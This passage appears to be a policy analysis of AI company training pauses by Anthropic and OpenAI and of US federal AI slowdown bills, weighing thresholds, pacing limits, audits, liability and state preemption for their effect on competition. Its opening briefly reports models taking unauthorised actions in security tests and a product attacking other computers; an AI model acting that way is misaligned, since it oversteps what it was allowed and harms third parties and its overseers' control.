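After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and stopped work on its next-generation Astra model. Anthropic paused some training after finding that its models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave safety work to the researchers who normally handle the first stage of training, and stopped developing some new features (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training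 after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). Axios added that neither company was stopping altogether.

These pauses must have been expensive, but both followed embarrassing failures. Even a company with no interest in the public good would want to fix a product that attacked other people's computers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". He also said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

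The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is better evidence, because he said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei promised to extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. He said the time had already helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in Anthropic's internal systems. The company also put off full internal use of one frontier model.

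Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks of its lead, because it did not stop all progress. Its staff could keep improving and selling existing models, and a company that postpones pretraining can use the chips for something else. A leader that did stop all progress for six weeks would lose about a third of a four-month lead.

The other, smaller commitment is that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next ones. That is less than a quarter of the lower figure Amodei recommends for everyone. If each new model let researchers work a quarter faster than the last, Anthropic would lose about three days of work at the new speed by waiting 14 days, and 18 by waiting 90. Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

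The promise that Anthropic dropped in February had gone further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that it required a pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the risk depends on what every developer does, and that the company would fall behind if it slowed down alone. In November Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei's promise leaves the judgement entirely to Anthropic, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find out it was wrong.

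### Facts that fit both readings

Much of the evidence that each side cites is what we would expect whether the companies want safety or protection.

| What happened | If the company mainly wants safety | If it mainly wants protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic offered to pause only if others did | It fears that a less careful rival would take over | It wants to keep its place |
| It dropped its promise to pause alone | A lone pause would not make the world safer | The promise could have cost it customers |
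| It recommends waiting 60–90 days but waits 14 | A long wait works only if everyone observes it | It wants the burden to fall on competitors too |
| It asked for help with antitrust law | Companies cannot otherwise make a reliable agreement | Companies cannot otherwise limit competition |
| Rival chief executives endorsed the plan | They have seen the same dangers | They would share the benefits |

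Anthropic's share offering is equally hard to interpret. Amodei called for a slowdown two months before the company listed on Nasdaq in November. A warning that its technology was dangerously powerful may have impressed some investors, but it could also have frightened them. AI-related shares fell around the world on the first trading day after his essay, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic was not yet on the market, so the fall mostly shows what investors expected for other companies, such as its suppliers. The essay that described the six-week delay appeared after Anthropic had sold its shares, so a bad reaction could not have reduced the amount it raised. The shares were up about 10 percent that day, at $101.10, compared with an offer price of $83.

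Sacks also suggested an ordinary commercial motive. Customers dislike models that behave unpredictably, he argued, so after the Hugging Face incident it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. This is plausible, but it undermines his own test, because a company that profits from slowing down has not shown that it is sincere. A company that slows down for this reason also doesn't need a law to protect it.

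Anthropic's defence of liability is hard to explain as a bid for protection, because a company seeking protection from the government would have asked for immunity from liability, the most valuable kind. The voluntary six-week delay is also evidence against that explanation, but weak evidence because the delay was so short. The strongest evidence for it is the request for permission to agree on limits to progress, since compulsory limits set by Congress would slow the companies without any private agreement. Amodei has now proposed compulsory limits as well, which weakens that evidence but does not eliminate it.

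January will be a harder test of the delay. If Anthropic is still not satisfied with its security and a competitor has released a better model by then, keeping the promise to wait longer will cost the company and its new shareholders far more than the first six weeks did.

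## Which provisions decide whether a slowdown law protects incumbents?

A slowdown law would protect the leading developers most if it limited how fast each company could improve its models, or if it made newcomers wait a long time for approval. A law that stopped all developers at the same level of capability and didn't restrict open-weight models would hurt the leaders most. Size thresholds and audit fees matter less to companies that can already afford to train a frontier model, although they get more attention.

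Five federal proposals were in circulation by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare these three in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider SAFE AI the strongest. A fourth proposal, from Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence. The fifth is a bill that Anthropic was circulating privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

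| Proposal | Who would evaluate models | When the government could stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar | A new cabinet-level agency | Always for superintelligence; for other advanced AI, until the agency has rules | Not mentioned in the sponsors' summary |
| FRONTIER | Licensed independent organisations | If it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Would survive under a November revision |
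| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Before release, unless the regulator approves it | Would survive |
| SAFE AI | Government staff inside the companies | If it seems unacceptably dangerous | Would survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators without a licence | After the government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Would lose force in some areas |

None of these is law, and bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then decide which ones to revive, because they will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

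### Thresholds

SAFE AI is aimed at frontier models and MONITOR at advanced ones. The most detailed thresholds are in the July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July version sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds its own duties to those of the tiers below.

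| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, both over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, regular reports on risks from internal use, registration and a fee |
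| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, both over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, with a report at least every six months |

A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argued that tying coverage to AI spending lets smaller innovators build technology without unnecessary red tape. The spending test also has a safety purpose. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post about the bill, predicts that the test will catch laboratories with modest revenue but enormous spending, such as SSI, the secretive company that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started.

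That prediction may be wrong, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both tests. A laboratory that sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. It would have to publish a report only when it released a model, so if it released none, its only regular duty would be to report serious incidents. This is very generous to entrants, but a company trying to build superintelligence in private could have fewer duties than one that sells a chatbot.

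The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has a similar gap. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would cover hardly any start-up. But a leading developer's newest model has no revenue from the previous year, so it could fall outside the law when people know least about it.

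Badly chosen thresholds can also penalise growth. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a charter system that would bar companies from owning both AI models and the infrastructure that runs them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that a company worth less than $1 billion would get its charter from a new agency, while one worth more would need Congress's approval. The plan is meant to reduce concentrated power, but a start-up worth $990 million would have good reason to sell itself before its next funding round took it over the threshold. Its larger competitors could also lobby Congress to refuse the charter, much as airlines once opposed new competitors before the Civil Aeronautics Board.

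### One entrant under two bills

Suppose that over three years a company has trained one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, spent $1.2 billion on AI and earned $49 million from customers. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the company is in the lowest tier.

A company that spends $400 million a year on AI becomes a large developer when its three-year revenue reaches $51 million. Once the law is fully in force, it has 90 days to publish a safety framework, hire an auditor, register and pay the fee. If these duties cost $10 million a year, they would add only 2.5 percent to its AI spending, though they would take more than half of its average yearly revenue of $17 million. A developer must spend an average of at least $333 million a year on AI to enter this tier, so a $10 million bill would never add more than about 3 percent.

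The fines are harder on this company than the audit. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. Eighteen days of one violation could cost more than the company's average yearly revenue. A developer with $68 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A cap set as a percentage of revenue would treat the two more equally.

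Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the extra $2 million in revenue would probably change nothing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, mentions no exemption for small companies. Whether the company's next model counted as advanced AI would matter much more. If it did, development would have to stop until the new agency was running and had rules and a review process. At the company's current rate of spending, each month of waiting could cost up to $33 million, more than three years of its assumed compliance costs under FRONTIER. The company could reduce the loss by renting out its chips.

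The leading developers would have to stop too, but they have far more revenue from existing models, which would continue if they could keep selling them. They may not be able to, because the bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and some models already on sale arguably meet that definition. If the agency agreed, the leaders would lose their main products. A violation could bring what the summary calls the corporate death penalty for a company, and up to 20 years in prison for a person.

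### Limits on level and limits on speed

SAFE AI is the only one of the three Commerce Department bills that deals directly with pacing. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to specify "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development and keep to them.

How the center used this power could affect competition more than any of the thresholds. Suppose the leading model scores 100 on a capability measure and a follower's model scores 80. If no model may score above 100, the follower can catch up. But if no model's score may rise by more than five points a quarter, and both companies use their full allowance, the follower will still be 20 points behind years later because it cannot legally improve any faster. The center could avoid this by applying the quarterly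 limit only to models above the leader's current level.

A limit on inputs such as computing power could protect the leading companies or weaken them, depending on how allowances are set. If every company got the same allowance, the leaders would lose the advantage of having more chips. If allowances were based on past use, as with the CFC quotas, the leaders would keep that advantage.

The center could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. At first this would probably hurt the leaders most, because they have the best models for automating research. But a newcomer with good models and few staff might be counting on automated research to catch up. Scarce human researchers would also become more valuable, and most already work for the leading companies.

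A law's start date also affects whether it protects incumbents. Most of SAFE AI would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. In those 18 months, the leading developers could get further ahead before any speed limit preserved the gap.

### Approval and evaluation

Under MONITOR, a developer of advanced AI would need approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current approach into law. Its effect on competition would depend on whether newcomers waited longer for approval than the leaders, as with the licence in the earlier timing example.

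A deadline for government testing could prevent long queues, but it would weaken the safety check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different framework, in which testing is compulsory but developers may release a model if testers miss the deadline. It points out that this rule binds only as far as the testers' capacity allows. If testers were short of staff, some models would be released untested. Without a deadline, the same shortage would delay every company in the queue, and those with no older product to sell would suffer most. More funding for testers would ease both problems.

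FRONTIER makes developers pay for evaluation. A large developer has to hire its own auditor, and a very large one also needs a licensed assessor. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. SAFE AI would put government evaluators inside the companies, which would remove most of the fixed cost of evaluation if taxpayers paid for them. If the government recovered the money through fees, it could charge in proportion to revenue or computing power, but a flat fee would bring back the fixed cost.

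Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If these developers do so, a law that requires audits will cost them little extra, while a company that reaches the frontier later will have to arrange audits from scratch.

Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, thinks both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). This is the kind of coalition Yandle described. But industry support is not unanimous. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports objections to the auditing and data-sharing duties in the June draft that preceded FRONTIER.

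The July text would also protect licensed organisations from being sued over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. This should make assessments cheaper and encourage more organisations to offer them, but it also gives assessors less reason to be careful. The protection seems to cover only assessments of very large developers, so an auditor working for our hypothetical entrant might charge more to cover the legal risk.

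The bill requires a yearly report on barriers to entry in the market for assessors, so its drafters were evidently worried about competition there. It doesn't require a similar report on competition among AI developers.

### Liability

SAFE AI would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, whereas FRONTIER neither creates nor removes developers' liability for harm.

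The cost of liability grows with use, unlike the cost of an audit. Suppose a model causes an average of 50 cents of damage per user each year, and an audit costs $10 million. A start-up with 200,000 users would expect to pay $100,000 in liability, while a leader with a billion users would expect to pay $500 million. Both would pay $10 million for the audit. Liability therefore looks like the provision least likely to protect incumbents.

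Amodei pointed out that a company can lose no more than it owns, a limit that applies most strongly to small companies. The law could require insurance, but an insurer might charge more to a newcomer with no safety record than to an established company. Business customers might also prefer a supplier that could afford to compensate victims, much as websites kept using Google under GDPR.

### State laws

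The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still have regulated how people use AI and protected children from it.

The leading developers would have faced federal duties at least as heavy as those in California, New York and Illinois, and would have gained mainly by avoiding tougher future state laws. Some medium-sized companies would have gained immediately. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue, but only $900 million in AI spending over three years, could be subject to the Illinois audit. Under the July text, it would have been too small for the federal audit, and Illinois could no longer have required its own.

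Trahan's November revision and SAFE AI would both let stronger state laws survive. Representative Sara Jacobs calls SAFE AI "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Safety advocates also want states to be free to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked for this in a September letter to the Senate, along with binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. They made no request about company size or competition. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft, but thought a similar bill with a narrower override of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

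CCIA, a technology trade group that wants a single national rulebook, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and does not show whether start-ups or incumbents would benefit more.

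Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) identifies another problem with a federal floor, which is that somebody has to decide whether a state law is "more protective". If courts decide this case by case, companies with large legal departments will have an advantage. State laws that exempt small developers, as the current ones mostly do, would reduce this burden more directly than a federal override.

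### Open weights and small models

FRONTIER does not ban open-weight models. Releasing a model's weights could count as a substantial change that requires a new public report. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could order a model's suspension. The suspension would also apply to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs, unless the order excluded them.

It is less clear whom such an order would bind. The order covers the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. A start-up that had downloaded the weights months earlier and never dealt with the publisher might not be covered. If it was, it could lose its product overnight because of somebody else's model, but if it was not, the dangerous copies would stay in use. A closed developer can withdraw a model from all its customers at once.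 Protecting competition conflicts most directly with reducing risk here, because a model that cannot be recalled is both a reliable alternative to the leaders' products and a lasting danger.

Two other provisions could burden open-weight developers without mentioning them. The Sanders–Casar definition includes AI that "can easily be modified" to reach human-level performance, and open-weight developers, unlike closed ones, can't control who modifies their models. Under SAFE AI's liability rule, an open-weight developer might face claims over copies it can't monitor and earns nothing from, unless the final text ends its responsibility when somebody else modifies the model.

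Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network raised a related worry in Illinois for start-ups that adapt open-weight models. FRONTIER counts the computing used for the original training as well as any later fine-tuning, so a company that spent $50,000 adapting a model that had already passed 10²⁶ operations might wonder whether it had become a frontier developer. The bill probably excludes the start-up, because it defines a frontier developer as one that trained such a model or started its training. An explicit exemption for computing done by someone else would remove the doubt.

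Sacks's objection to outside evaluators policing companies behind the frontier is strongest for small custom models, such as one a hospital adapts to summarise its records. An audit could cost more than the model and would be unlikely to prevent a catastrophe.

The reply, which Newsom also made when he vetoed SB 1047, is that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. A small model built to design viruses or attack computer networks might be more dangerous than a huge one that writes advertising. The regulator could not easily act on this under FRONTIER, because it may raise the thresholds but not lower them. That restriction protects start-ups from the drift that Dean Ball describes, but it means Congress would have to pass another law to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

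A law could cover small models only if they had specific dangerous abilities. This would exempt the hospital but still cover the company designing viruses. But somebody has to test a model to find out what it can do, and a start-up may not know in advance whether the law will cover its model. Free government screening for small developers would reduce the cost of testing and the uncertainty, if it were quick.
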